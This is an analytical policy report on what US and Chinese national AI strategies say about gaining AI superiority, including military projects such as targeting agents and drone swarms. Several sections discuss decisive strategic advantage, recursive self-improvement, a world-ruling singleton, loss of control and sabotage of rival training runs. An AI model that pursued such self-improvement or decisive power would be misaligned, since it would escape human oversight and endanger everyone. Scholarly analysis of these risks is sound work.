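# What National Strategy Documents Say States Would Do with AI Superiority

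## Which documents say what governments want AI leadership for?

A national AI strategy is a government's public account of what it wants from artificial intelligence and how it plans to get it. The United States and China have each published several, and nearly all of them say in some form that the country must lead the world in AI. They use words such as leadership, dominance, preeminence and advantage, though exactly what those words mean is a separate question. This report uses "AI superiority" for the idea they share, which is having more capable AI than rivals or making better use of it.

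It is hard to find out what a government would do with a lead in AI, because the answers are spread across documents that differ widely in legal force. Some are orders to ministries, and one is closer to a prospectus. The six most important are a Chinese plan from 2017 and five American texts published between October 2024 and June 2026.

### The Chinese plan of 2017

The oldest is *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council. The State Council sent the plan to every provincial government, every ministry and every institution under its direct control, with a one-line instruction to implement it carefully. The plan is therefore an order to the civil administration, but a loose one, as shown by the English text in *Full Translation* (2017) from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. Part VI puts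 a leading group on science and technology reform in charge of coordination, gives the Ministry of Science and Technology the daily work through a new implementation office, and calls for annual and mid-term evaluations. Part IV, on funding, points to existing government funds, venture capital and company investment, and gives the market the dominant role, but does not specify an amount.

Ministries then fill in the detail. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), for example, is a three-year plan in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set concrete metrics for the period to 2020. The State Council also issues instructions called "opinions". Its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which CSET at Georgetown University translated as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), went to the same provinces and ministries. The five-year plan ranks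 above all of these. The national legislature approves it, and the rest of the state uses it as the framework for its own plans and budgets.

A leader's speech has no articles or deadlines, and in the United States it binds nobody. In China, speeches carry more weight in practice. In the 2017 plan, the State Council tells officials to study and carry out the spirit of Xi Jinping's speeches, and officials whose promotion depends on the Party have a strong reason to do so.

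China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists the plan as still valid. Of the plan's three target years, 2020 and 2025 have passed and 2030 remains.

### Five American texts in twenty months

President Biden signed the first of these, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October 2024. It is usually called NSM-25. A national security memorandum is a letter in which the president tells the heads of departments and agencies what to do. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that such a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order and stays in force after the president who signed it leaves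 office, until a later president acts. Executive orders must appear in the Federal Register, the government's gazette, but memoranda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, appear there only when the president finds that they have general applicability and legal effect.

Such directives bind officials but reach companies only indirectly, and they work only where the president already holds the relevant power. Congress can refuse to fund a directive. It can also repeal one that rests on a statute, though perhaps not one that rests on the president's own constitutional powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains. Presidents have the strongest authority to issue directives on national security. *Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024) tested national security directives against three rival theories of presidential power and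 concluded that all three permit them, to varying extents. Presidents have used them well beyond military matters. Reagan issued one in 1986 to help machine-tool makers, and Biden issued one in 2022 about fishing vessels suspected of using forced labour.

Biden closed NSM-25 with a clause saying that nobody can enforce it in court, and Trump put the same clause in both of his own AI directives. Only the government itself can enforce these directives, through reports, budgets and dismissals. Biden relied on reports, requiring seven agency heads to account to him for their tasks within 270 days and then yearly for at least five years.

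The first Trump document is the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179. Its one sentence of policy commits the United States to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance". The order also gave three presidential advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The White House published the resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. The three advisers signed it, and the president's only direct contribution is an epigraph. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) note in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, that the plan is not formally binding. Its bullet points are headed "Recommended Policy Actions", and agencies may choose whether to follow them. But recommendations can become orders quickly. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website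 lists three executive orders from the same day, on AI exports, data-centre permits and "woke AI" in government, all subjects on which the plan makes recommendations.

The next document, the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), is a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 (the Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists it as one of three memoranda from that day, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. A ministry's strategy binds only its own people, but it can bind them tightly because its author controls their budgets. Hegseth gave each military department and command 30 days to name at least three AI projects, set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute,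 and warned that exercises without meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. The money comes from the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill and from a reserve of withheld funds. The strategy also affects companies through their contracts, which were to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

The latest text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It is unrelated to NSM-11, Biden's memorandum on fishing. Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so anything written before June 2026 that treats NSM-25 as current policy is out of date. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 was replaced because it was outdated and burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as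 a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

Biden wrote the old memorandum, NSM-25, to fulfil an instruction in his Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14179, Trump then ordered a review of everything done under 14110. NSM-25 nevertheless remained in effect for more than 16 months, as the Office of Legal Counsel's rule would predict. Only the first round of yearly reports had come due before the rescission.

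| Text | Issuer and date | Length | Addressees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | State Council, 8 July 2017 (released 20 July) | about 89,000 characters in English | provincial governments, ministries, State Council institutions | in force |
| NSM-25 | President Biden, 24 October 2024 | 21 pages | 26 officials | rescinded 5 June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14179 | President Trump, 23 January 2025 | 2 pages | executive branch, with the main task for three advisers | in force |
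| Action Plan | White House, 23 July 2025 | 28 pages | federal agencies | current, not binding |
| Pentagon strategy | Secretary Hegseth, 9 January 2026 | 6 pages | Pentagon leadership, combatant commanders, agency directors | in force |
| NSPM-11 | President Trump, 5 June 2026 | about 18,700 characters | 15 officials | in force |

Biden's addressees included the Secretary of Commerce, the ambassador to the United Nations, and the heads of the science foundation and the foreign aid agency. His memorandum directed Commerce to run voluntary safety tests of commercial models and diplomats to promote international norms. Trump's addressees are mostly security officials and include none of these four. The foreign aid agency had closed by then, so not every omission reflects a decision about AI.

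### Purposes, tasks and recommendations

These texts mix stated purposes, ordered tasks and recommendations, which are easy to confuse. A stated purpose is the reason a government gives for wanting the lead in AI. An ordered task has a named agency and a deadline. A recommendation may also have a named agency, but the agency is free to ignore it. Readers can distinguish them by checking who must act, by what date, and what happens if nobody does.

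In the purpose clause of NSPM-11, Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He also wants to protect American troops, make operations precise enough to spare civilians, and keep technical overmatch, the military's term for being too strong for an opponent to compete effectively.

Then come eleven dated tasks. Four were due in 90 days, on 3 September 2026. The Secretary of War was to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The budget office and a committee on national security systems were to write a policy for governing AI in those systems, and the budget office and the president's science adviser were to draw up a roadmap for computing power. The fourth item is a classified annex. Another seven were due in 120 days, on 3 October:

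- faster buying of the newest models from several vendors
- partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft and attack
- shared exchanges of data and models
- a reserve of outside experts
- a training curriculum
- a joint strategy for managing AI risk
- standard test methods

Although the purpose concerns adversaries, the public tasks concern the supply of models, computers, staff and rules. None of them directs an agency to use the advantage against an adversary once the United States has it. The closest is an undated order to the Director of National Intelligence to collect and analyse foreign AI technology. Trump has announced that he wants a decisive advantage and has ordered the security agencies to get frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to their staff quickly, but he has not publicly ordered any use of that advantage.

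Some sentences are hard to classify. For example, Trump requires that the security agencies' use of AI always be consistent with civil liberties, a binding duty with no deadline and no product to check. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to fulfil this duty. The complaint is fair as far as the public text goes, though more detail would belong in the governance policy due in September.

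In the Action Plan, the White House recommends that the Pentagon, with the intelligence director's office, regularly compare how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI. The Pentagon is responsible for the work, but the recommendation has no deadline and isn't binding. China's 2017 plan sets many dates but makes few agencies responsible for meeting them. The State Council wants a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030, but no ministry is responsible for reaching that figure. Part VI instructs officials to break the tasks down and assign them later. DigiChina's translators call the plan "aspirational", which seems right for the targets but a little unfair to the administrative arrangements for pursuing them.

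### Secret annexes, translations and intended readers

These findings cover only what governments publish. NSM-25 had a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It evidently gave agencies orders, because Biden told them to report on their tasks under it as well as under the public sections. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a new annex within 90 days without naming who would write it. In the Pentagon strategy, Hegseth mentions several annexes, one of them sent under separate cover, that contain "special initiatives" he wants to speed up. Presidents often keep whole national security directives secret for years or decades. The uses of AI that outsiders would most like to know about, such as offensive cyber operations or plans for a particular war, are the most likely to be in such documents. If a public text doesn't mention a use, that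 is therefore weak evidence that the government has no plan for it.

China's secrecy is harder to measure. The Chinese original of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) has a note under the date saying that the document is for public release, which suggests that other documents are not. The State Council addressed the plan to civilian bodies, while China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, so military detail would not have belonged in it.

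Translations of China's AI development plan are inconsistent, even in the title. DigiChina's translators first wrote "Next Generation" and later changed it to "New Generation", while the Japanese version, *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017), kept "next". The Japanese agency that made it warns readers to consult the Chinese before quoting it or relying on it for important decisions. DigiChina's English also needs checking against the Chinese. In it, the State Council wants AI to support "military deduction", which is hard to understand without knowing that the Chinese term, *junshi tuiyan*, means wargaming. China's policy of moving technology both ways between civilian and military use appears as "civil-military integration" in one passage and "military-civilian integration" in another. Many American writers call it "military-civil fusion", which sounds more sinister.

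Small words cause bigger translation problems. In the English translation, China should become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", so the original could describe the leading centre or one of a few. The translation also uses "will" for the levels China's AI is to reach by 2020 and 2025, and "should" for those it is to reach by 2030. The Chinese has neither verb, so sorting the sentences by how firmly they command would partly measure the translators' choices.

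Finally, governments use these documents to get things from their readers. Hegseth says that future funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use an AI system and what it does for the mission, which gives every office in the Pentagon a reason to describe its work as AI. Trump's computing roadmap needs appropriations, and legislators find it easier to vote money for a race than for an upgrade. Biden wrote in NSM-25, with allies in mind, that success would depend on American leadership in global norms as well as in technology. The State Council tells Chinese officials to publicise progress in AI and guide public opinion about it.

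Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than boasts, but they can also be self-serving. In the 2017 plan, the State Council concedes that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, but this also helps make the case for research funding. Trump's advisers admit in the Action Plan (archive copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. This admission is more convincing because it sits awkwardly with the plan's main theme of speed.

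## What do the documents mean by being ahead, and what do they say comes after?

Biden, Trump and China's State Council have each stated the goal of their AI policy in a phrase or two. The phrases sound similar but describe different goals, and most are too vague for anyone to tell when the country has reached its goal.

| Text | Goal as worded | Against whom | Measure or date for the goal | What the lead is for |
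|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | "world's primary AI innovation center" | no country named | steps for 2020, 2025 and 2030 | economic power, defence, national rejuvenation |
| NSM-25 | "preeminence" in technology plus leadership on norms | "strategic competitors" | none | security, growth, managing AI's risks with allies |
| Executive Order 14179 | "global AI dominance" | nobody named | none | human flourishing, competitiveness, security |
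| Action Plan | "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | "global competitors" | none | setting standards, economic and military benefits |
| Pentagon strategy | "Military AI Dominance" | "adversaries" | speed of adoption | more lethal and efficient forces |
| NSPM-11 | "decisive and enduring AI advantage" | "any and all adversaries" | none | protecting troops, precision, overmatch |

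### From leadership to dominance

Biden's NSM-25 sets the hardest test of success because it requires the United States both to be preeminent in technology and to lead in developing global norms and institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values. Biden expected the lead to bring military applications and economic growth, prevent strategic surprise, and let like-minded partners deal together with misuse and accidents. Of the American texts, NSM-25 comes closest to a plan for using a lead to improve safety.

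In Executive Order 14179, Trump dropped the part about norms and made the goal "global AI dominance", to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also used "leadership" in the order's title and purpose section, without explaining how dominance differs. In ordinary English the difference is large, since a leader may be only slightly ahead, while a dominant power has everyone else subordinate to it.

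The January 2025 order treats AI dominance as a means to flourishing, competitiveness and security. By December, dominance had also become one of the goals of AI leadership. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order aimed at state AI laws, Trump wrote that leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The order's policy section repeats the January phrase about global AI dominance but replaces the three earlier goals with a method, light national regulation.

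The strongest wording is in Trump's epigraph to the Action Plan, which calls for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged". A country can get ahead by working faster than its competitors, but it can only be unchallenged if they give up or it stops them. Read literally, the epigraph is a demand about how other countries behave. However, it is the one part of a non-binding plan that recommends nothing, so it supports only limited conclusions.

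The three advisers who signed the plan are more practical. They want America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to lead in applying them, and they say whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. These are three separate ways of being ahead, since a country with the second-best models could still have the largest ecosystem if it gave them away and enough people built on them.

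Some of Congress's advisers have a similar worry. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) is a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report to it on relations with China. *Two Loops* argues that open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can use them widely and gather industrial data, with less and less need for the newest chips. Even if American controls kept China from training the best models, China could still build an AI advantage in its factories. The United States would then be ahead in model quality but might be behind in industrial use.

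The American documents are also inconsistent about whether the United States is already dominant. Trump's January 2025 order speaks of sustaining dominance, which assumes that the country has it. The Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in a race to "achieve" dominance, then three sentences later describes the January order as a call to "retain" it.

### Rivals and yardsticks

None of the American documents names China in its statement of the goal, though China is widely understood to be the rival they mean. Biden wrote of strategic competitors, and Hegseth of adversaries and "the enemy". Trump's advisers name China only later, when they discuss its influence in standards bodies, its fast-growing electricity grid and the censorship in its models. China's State Council likewise names no rival in the opening parts of its 2017 plan, which refer only to "the world's major developed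 countries" in DigiChina's translation.

Diplomacy probably explains most of the decision not to name a rival, but the omission also leaves the goal without an end point. The United States could measure a lead over China and one day judge it sufficient, but it could never finish securing an advantage over "any and all adversaries", the phrase Trump uses in NSPM-11, because that includes countries that are not adversaries yet and groups that don't exist yet.

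Only the State Council set dates. China's technology was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020. Some Chinese technologies and applications were to lead the world by 2025, and Chinese theory, technology and applications in general were to lead by 2030. The State Council also gave a rough starting point, ranking China second in the world for AI papers and patents in 2017. The 2030 goal is the vaguest, given the doubt over how to translate "primary", but it is specific enough for officials in 2030 to debate whether China has met it.

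The American documents lack target dates partly because the United States was already ahead and wanted to stay there, which is a goal with no end date. China's State Council admitted that China was behind, so it could say when it hoped to catch up. This difference makes the Chinese plan look more methodical than it may be.

American officials have ordered or recommended assessments of AI competition, but the two described here don't define a result that would count as dominance. Biden gave his economic adviser 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the private AI sector's competitive advantage, which could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity. The Action Plan recommends that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre compare American systems with those of adversaries and report on the state of international competition.

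The most concrete measures are in the Pentagon strategy, and they cover only the Pentagon's own performance. Hegseth ordered the Department of War to track how fast its showcase projects deploy AI and to arrange for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He calls this "AI Model Parity", meaning parity with what the companies sell. Trump took up the same idea in NSPM-11, which tells agencies to close the "capability gap" between the public and the government's own security staff. These targets are sensible for a slow bureaucracy, but the Pentagon could meet the 30-day target every time and still fall behind a foreign army that made better use of the AI it had.

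### A race without a finish line

The Action Plan says in its introduction that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race." The part of the space race that Americans remember winning had a goal anyone could understand. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. The Americans met that goal in July 1969, and several hundred million people watched on television.

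The Action Plan contains no such task. The advisers call it a "roadmap to victory" but never say what would count as victory. They come closest with the claim about the largest AI ecosystem, but they don't say whether size means data centres, users, revenue or something else, and a country that is largest one year can be second the next. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Marco Rubio, one of the three signatories, described success as a world that "continues to run on American technology". A market leader would hope for the same thing. The word "continues" implies that the world already runs on American technology, so on Rubio's account winning means that things stay as they are.

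The advisers say winning would bring Americans a golden age, with an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. They say AI will help people discover materials, make drugs and read ancient scrolls that scholars had thought unreadable. Almost none of this depends on coming first. A scholar in Ohio can read a scroll with an American model whether or not a laboratory in Beijing has a slightly better one. The advisers give only half a sentence to the benefits that might depend on coming first, which are the power to set standards and the military advantage.

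The aftermath of the moon landing is also an awkward precedent for the AI race. The Americans made five more landings and stopped in 1972. The Soviet Union kept flying, turned to space stations, and in 1975 docked a spacecraft with an American one in orbit. The United States gained prestige and some useful technology, but no new power over the Soviet Union. If the stakes in AI are as high as the advisers suggest, the space race is the wrong comparison.

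Less than six months after the Action Plan, Hegseth used a different metaphor. He wrote of an "AI arms race" and told his staff that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future". This is more candid, because an arms race can end in an agreement, exhaustion or war, but has no finish line. Trump's defence secretary was therefore preparing for a contest with no route to victory, although Trump's advisers had promised one.

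### Would any of these leads be decisive?

Theorists of advanced AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage," which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination of the world. A country can be the strongest military power and still fall far short of that. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it couldn't keep the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

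Bostrom argues that AI might give one project a decisive lead because it could speed up AI research. If a project built a system better than people at designing AI, that system could produce a better successor, which would produce a better one still, with each step taking less time than the last. A project that started a few months ahead could then pull so far away that no rival would catch up before it was able to act. If progress is slow enough for rivals to catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work or hiring its staff, the lead never becomes decisive. A project with a decisive lead would still have to choose whether to use it, and one possible result is what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-making authority for the whole world.

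NSPM-11 comes closest in its wording to describing an advantage that would let one state rule the world. Trump wants an advantage that is "decisive", lasting and effective against every adversary. But soldiers used "decisive" long before anyone theorised about AI. In NSM-25, Biden wrote that American security agencies had sought "a decisive edge" with radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion. These technologies mattered a great deal, but none gave its owner that kind of power. Trump's orders in NSPM-11, such as faster purchasing and better training, fit that older meaning. The memorandum defines eleven terms at the end, including "robustness" and "steerability", but not "advantage" or "overmatch".

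A passage late in the Action Plan is stronger evidence against the grand reading. The advisers want the government to test American frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly because these dangers are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will possess "in the near future". The advisers evidently expected rivals to catch up with today's American models before long. A country can keep such a lead for decades if it keeps advancing, but it is never far enough ahead to dictate terms. Another passage compares AI's need for infrastructure with that of earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread to everyone.

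None of the five American texts mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across practically all mental work. Self-improving AI appears once, indirectly, in NSM-25. In that memorandum, Biden told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, partly to check whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. Bostrom saw this ability as a possible route to supremacy, but NSM-25 lists it as a hazard, alongside biological weapons. Trump rescinded the memorandum.

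The State Council's goals for 2025 and 2030 include breakthroughs in AI that learns autonomously and in "brain-inspired" intelligence. It lists these as research fields and doesn't suggest that either would settle the competition. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI. If he is right, the two countries may be pursuing different goals, though the American texts don't commit the United States to AGI either.

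### Two advisory texts that name the prize

Advisers outside the executive branch have been more explicit. In November 2024, the first recommendation in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the US-China commission's annual report, asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders American factories must fill first.

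The commission's 2024 definition of AGI sets an end point for the race, but an unclear one. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", and added in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different thresholds, because matching an average worker is much easier than surpassing the best mathematician alive. A government could declare victory at the first while its rival was still working toward the second. *Two Loops* still cited the definition in March 2026.

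The commissioners also explained why they wanted to be first. In the same chapter, they predicted that a lead in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, would tip the balance of power and bring economic benefits "far into the 21st century". Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, quoted the commissioner Jacob Helberg making much the same argument from history.

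The Manhattan Project gave the United States an atomic monopoly that lasted only four years. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission mentions that China had its own bomb by 1964 and treats this as an early example of Beijing's determination to master foreign technology, but it is also an example of how a first mover's lead shrinks over time.

The commissioners did not say what the United States would do with AGI once it had it. Axios (2025) interviewed two of them the following February and asked about the fear that people could lose control of such a system. Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks along the way which "we're gonna have to confront". Asked what the project would involve, he said it would have to work through contracts with companies and that the commission had "sort of left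 that to the executive branch". His colleague Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

Axios had asked whether anyone could control AGI, and Kuiken's answer was about who should have it. Many people in democracies share Kuiken's preference for American control, but even if the United States gets AGI first, someone still has to decide what the country does next. Neither commissioner offered a view on that.

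Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang considered rivals much more closely in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They took the possibility of a decisive lead seriously and argued that openly pursuing one would backfire. A state that saw its rival closing in on superintelligence would have to expect permanent subordination, or a catastrophe if the rival lost control of its system. It would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project first. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, move on to physical strikes on data centres, which are large and hard to hide.

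*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states hold back from seeking AI supremacy because rivals would act to stop them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that governments should keep it stable. On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AGI looks dangerous because it would openly be a bid for supremacy, the kind of project rivals have most reason to stop.

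The argument depends on rivals being able to see what the others are doing. Satellites can reveal a data centre, but spies may not notice that the models inside have begun to speed up research. States that can't tell when a rival is close may strike far too early or not at all. Like the commission, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a large enough lead in AI could upset the balance of power. The commission concluded that the United States should hurry, but the three authors concluded that its rivals would try to stop it.

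### Why the governments are silent about victory

The simplest explanation is that the governments have no plan for what follows. Kuiken's answers support this, since he and his fellow commissioners had thought harder about AGI than most people in Washington and had still left the hard part for later. The muddle over whether the US needs to achieve dominance or retain it also supports this, as does the expectation that adversaries will soon have similar models. Officials who don't believe a moment of total superiority is coming have no reason to plan for it. They may be right that it isn't coming, or they may not have considered the possibility.

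Another possibility is that the plans exist but are secret. The American directives have classified annexes, and a president who had decided how to use an overwhelming lead against China would be very unlikely to publish the decision. The Pentagon strategy contains at least one hint of secret plans. Hegseth describes an intelligence project that will move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", but does not say what the pressure is or whom it will target.

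Governments could also be keeping quiet out of prudence. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, publishing a plan for what to do after winning would give rivals a reason to prevent the win. Such a plan would also constrain future presidents, and a memorandum on procurement is not where a government would normally discuss world domination.

Prudence doesn't fit well with what Trump did publish, though. His texts openly state a wish to dominate, and none describes what rivals could expect from a dominant United States. A cautious government would hide that wish and publicize the restraint it meant to show afterwards. Biden came closer to this with his talk of norms and shared benefits.

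Secrecy is a better explanation for a missing war plan than for a missing statement of aims. In August 1941, Roosevelt and Churchill published the Atlantic Charter, a one-page description of the peace they hoped to see after the defeat of Nazi Germany. They renounced territorial gains and promised that peoples could choose their own governments, without revealing how or where they would fight. A president could write a similar page about AI without declassifying anything. Nobody has done so, which suggests that there is little secret thinking about what the lead is ultimately for. The public texts can't settle whether secret plans exist for particular operations.

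## Which military uses does the United States put first?

The United States' firmest orders to its armed forces on AI are to provide a steady supply of new commercial models to the Pentagon's three million staff. Tools that help commanders find and choose targets come next, roughly level with swarms of small drones. These priorities date from 2026. Biden's 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan deal mostly with recruitment, contracts and computers. American leaders have not explained publicly what they would do after winning an AI race.

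### Staff, contracts and computers

Section 4 of NSM-25 covers the government's own use of AI, which Biden treated in the public text mainly as a problem of capacity. He gave the Pentagon and other security agencies 120 days to identify AI training for their existing staff, and told them to use every available power, including faster security clearances, to recruit people who already had the skills. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days, the group had to propose changes to federal purchasing rules that would speed up purchases and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The proposals also had to include objective measures of safety.

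Agencies had tended to use a separate AI tool for each job. Biden thought a shared general-purpose model might do many of those jobs better, and he told the Pentagon and the intelligence director to make it easier for several agencies to buy and use the same one. Sharing saves money and effort, but a flaw in one model can turn up in every agency that relies on it.

Biden's memorandum also gave the Pentagon 150 days to judge whether the United States could develop and field AI jointly with selected allies and partners, and to list possible countries, projects and ways of testing the results. It ordered only a study and did not commit anyone to building anything.

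The Action Plan, written by Trump's advisers, gives defence less than a page. It argues that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively to keep America's "global military preeminence". It recommends that the Pentagon set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, starting with a study of what such a facility would need. The plan also calls on the Pentagon to list the operational and support tasks most worth automating, and to switch each one permanently to AI once the automation succeeds. It wants military colleges to teach AI in every subject.

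The section's most warlike recommendation is for agreements with data-centre companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency, so that it could use AI fully in a major conflict. This suggests that the military would need more computing power in a major war than it owns. Elsewhere, the plan calls for military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states, on the grounds that AI is likely to be used with some of the government's most sensitive data.

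### Seven projects with a six-month deadline

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, a Department of War memorandum, is much more concrete about fighting. It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", meant to show everyone else how fast the department can work. Each has a single leader, whom the memorandum doesn't name, and reports monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Each also had to demonstrate something with its intended users by 9 July 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), under Cameron Stanley, supplies the projects with computing, data and models.

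Agent Network is the project closest to command decisions. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, often in many steps and using other software. In January, Hegseth described agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it). The June launch announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes a narrower role, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Under that description, agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The work builds on software from Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, and Lumbra, a newer firm. The American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and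 Europe are the first partners.

The January and June descriptions are compatible if a person approves every strike. But the announcement also promises to shorten the time between spotting a development and acting on it. A commander who received options in seconds and then spent an hour checking them would lose most of the promised time savings.

The Pentagon was buying this kind of tool before Hegseth wrote his strategy. In March 2025, it hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype that combines language models with simulations to help commanders plan campaigns and test them against possible enemy moves (Defense One, *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*, 2025).

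Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) says that governing all the agents being built across the department will be nearly impossible. A defence intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that offices were building agents with enthusiasm, but that tracking them all was a major challenge. The article also reports a less serious doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, and so must fail on tasks that need more. This is a weak objection to agents because they can work through a problem over many tokens and hand calculations to other programs.

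CDAO concedes in its call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), that the United States lacks both the inventory and the doctrine to use cheap robots in large coordinated groups. To fix this, it plans to hold a field event every quarter, called a Crucible, where troops and companies develop drones, software and tactics together. Each package that works should be ready for a military unit within 90 days.

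Companies had to show at least four small drones flying together with weak or no radio links, using software that could control different manufacturers' aircraft. The missions include reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for locating a target, pinning it down and attacking it. CDAO wants drones that can complete such missions autonomously but remain under "meaningful human command". It doesn't explain how a commander would stay in charge of a swarm after the enemy had jammed the radio. The Pentagon's separate rules on autonomous weapons are supposed to deal with that.

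Ender's Foundry will build simulations and is meant to connect them more closely with real operations. Hegseth gives no technical details, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force has separately asked for software that could run as many as 10,000 simulations for each decision, faster than real time. Many runs show commanders the range of likely results, whereas a single run might be a fluke. However, more runs don't correct a wrong assumption about how the enemy will behave, because every run uses the same assumption.

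Hegseth wants Open Arsenal to turn technical intelligence (information about foreign weapons and equipment) into American weapons "in hours not years". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says the goal is "kinetic weapons", which do physical damage, but Hegseth didn't write "kinetic". Nobody can design, test and manufacture a missile in hours, so the promise is more believable for software, such as new code that lets a jammer recognise an enemy radar. A CDAO notice for a June hackathon in San Diego fits that reading, since it invited troops and technology companies to write working software for Open Arsenal and other projects.

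Hegseth says only that Project Grant will replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" and produce "interpretable results". He may want AI to measure how a rival reacts to American moves so that commanders can adjust their next one. The name may refer to Ulysses S. Grant, who wore down the Confederacy by pressing its armies on several fronts at once. That would suit such a project, but this is guesswork.

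The last two projects, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are mostly for office work. GenAI.mil is a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples, and Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* adds OpenAI's models and reports more than 1.2 million users by April. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a playbook for building agents that handle the department's routine work. Some of this work is important in wartime, because an army that takes months to order spare parts will run short of them.

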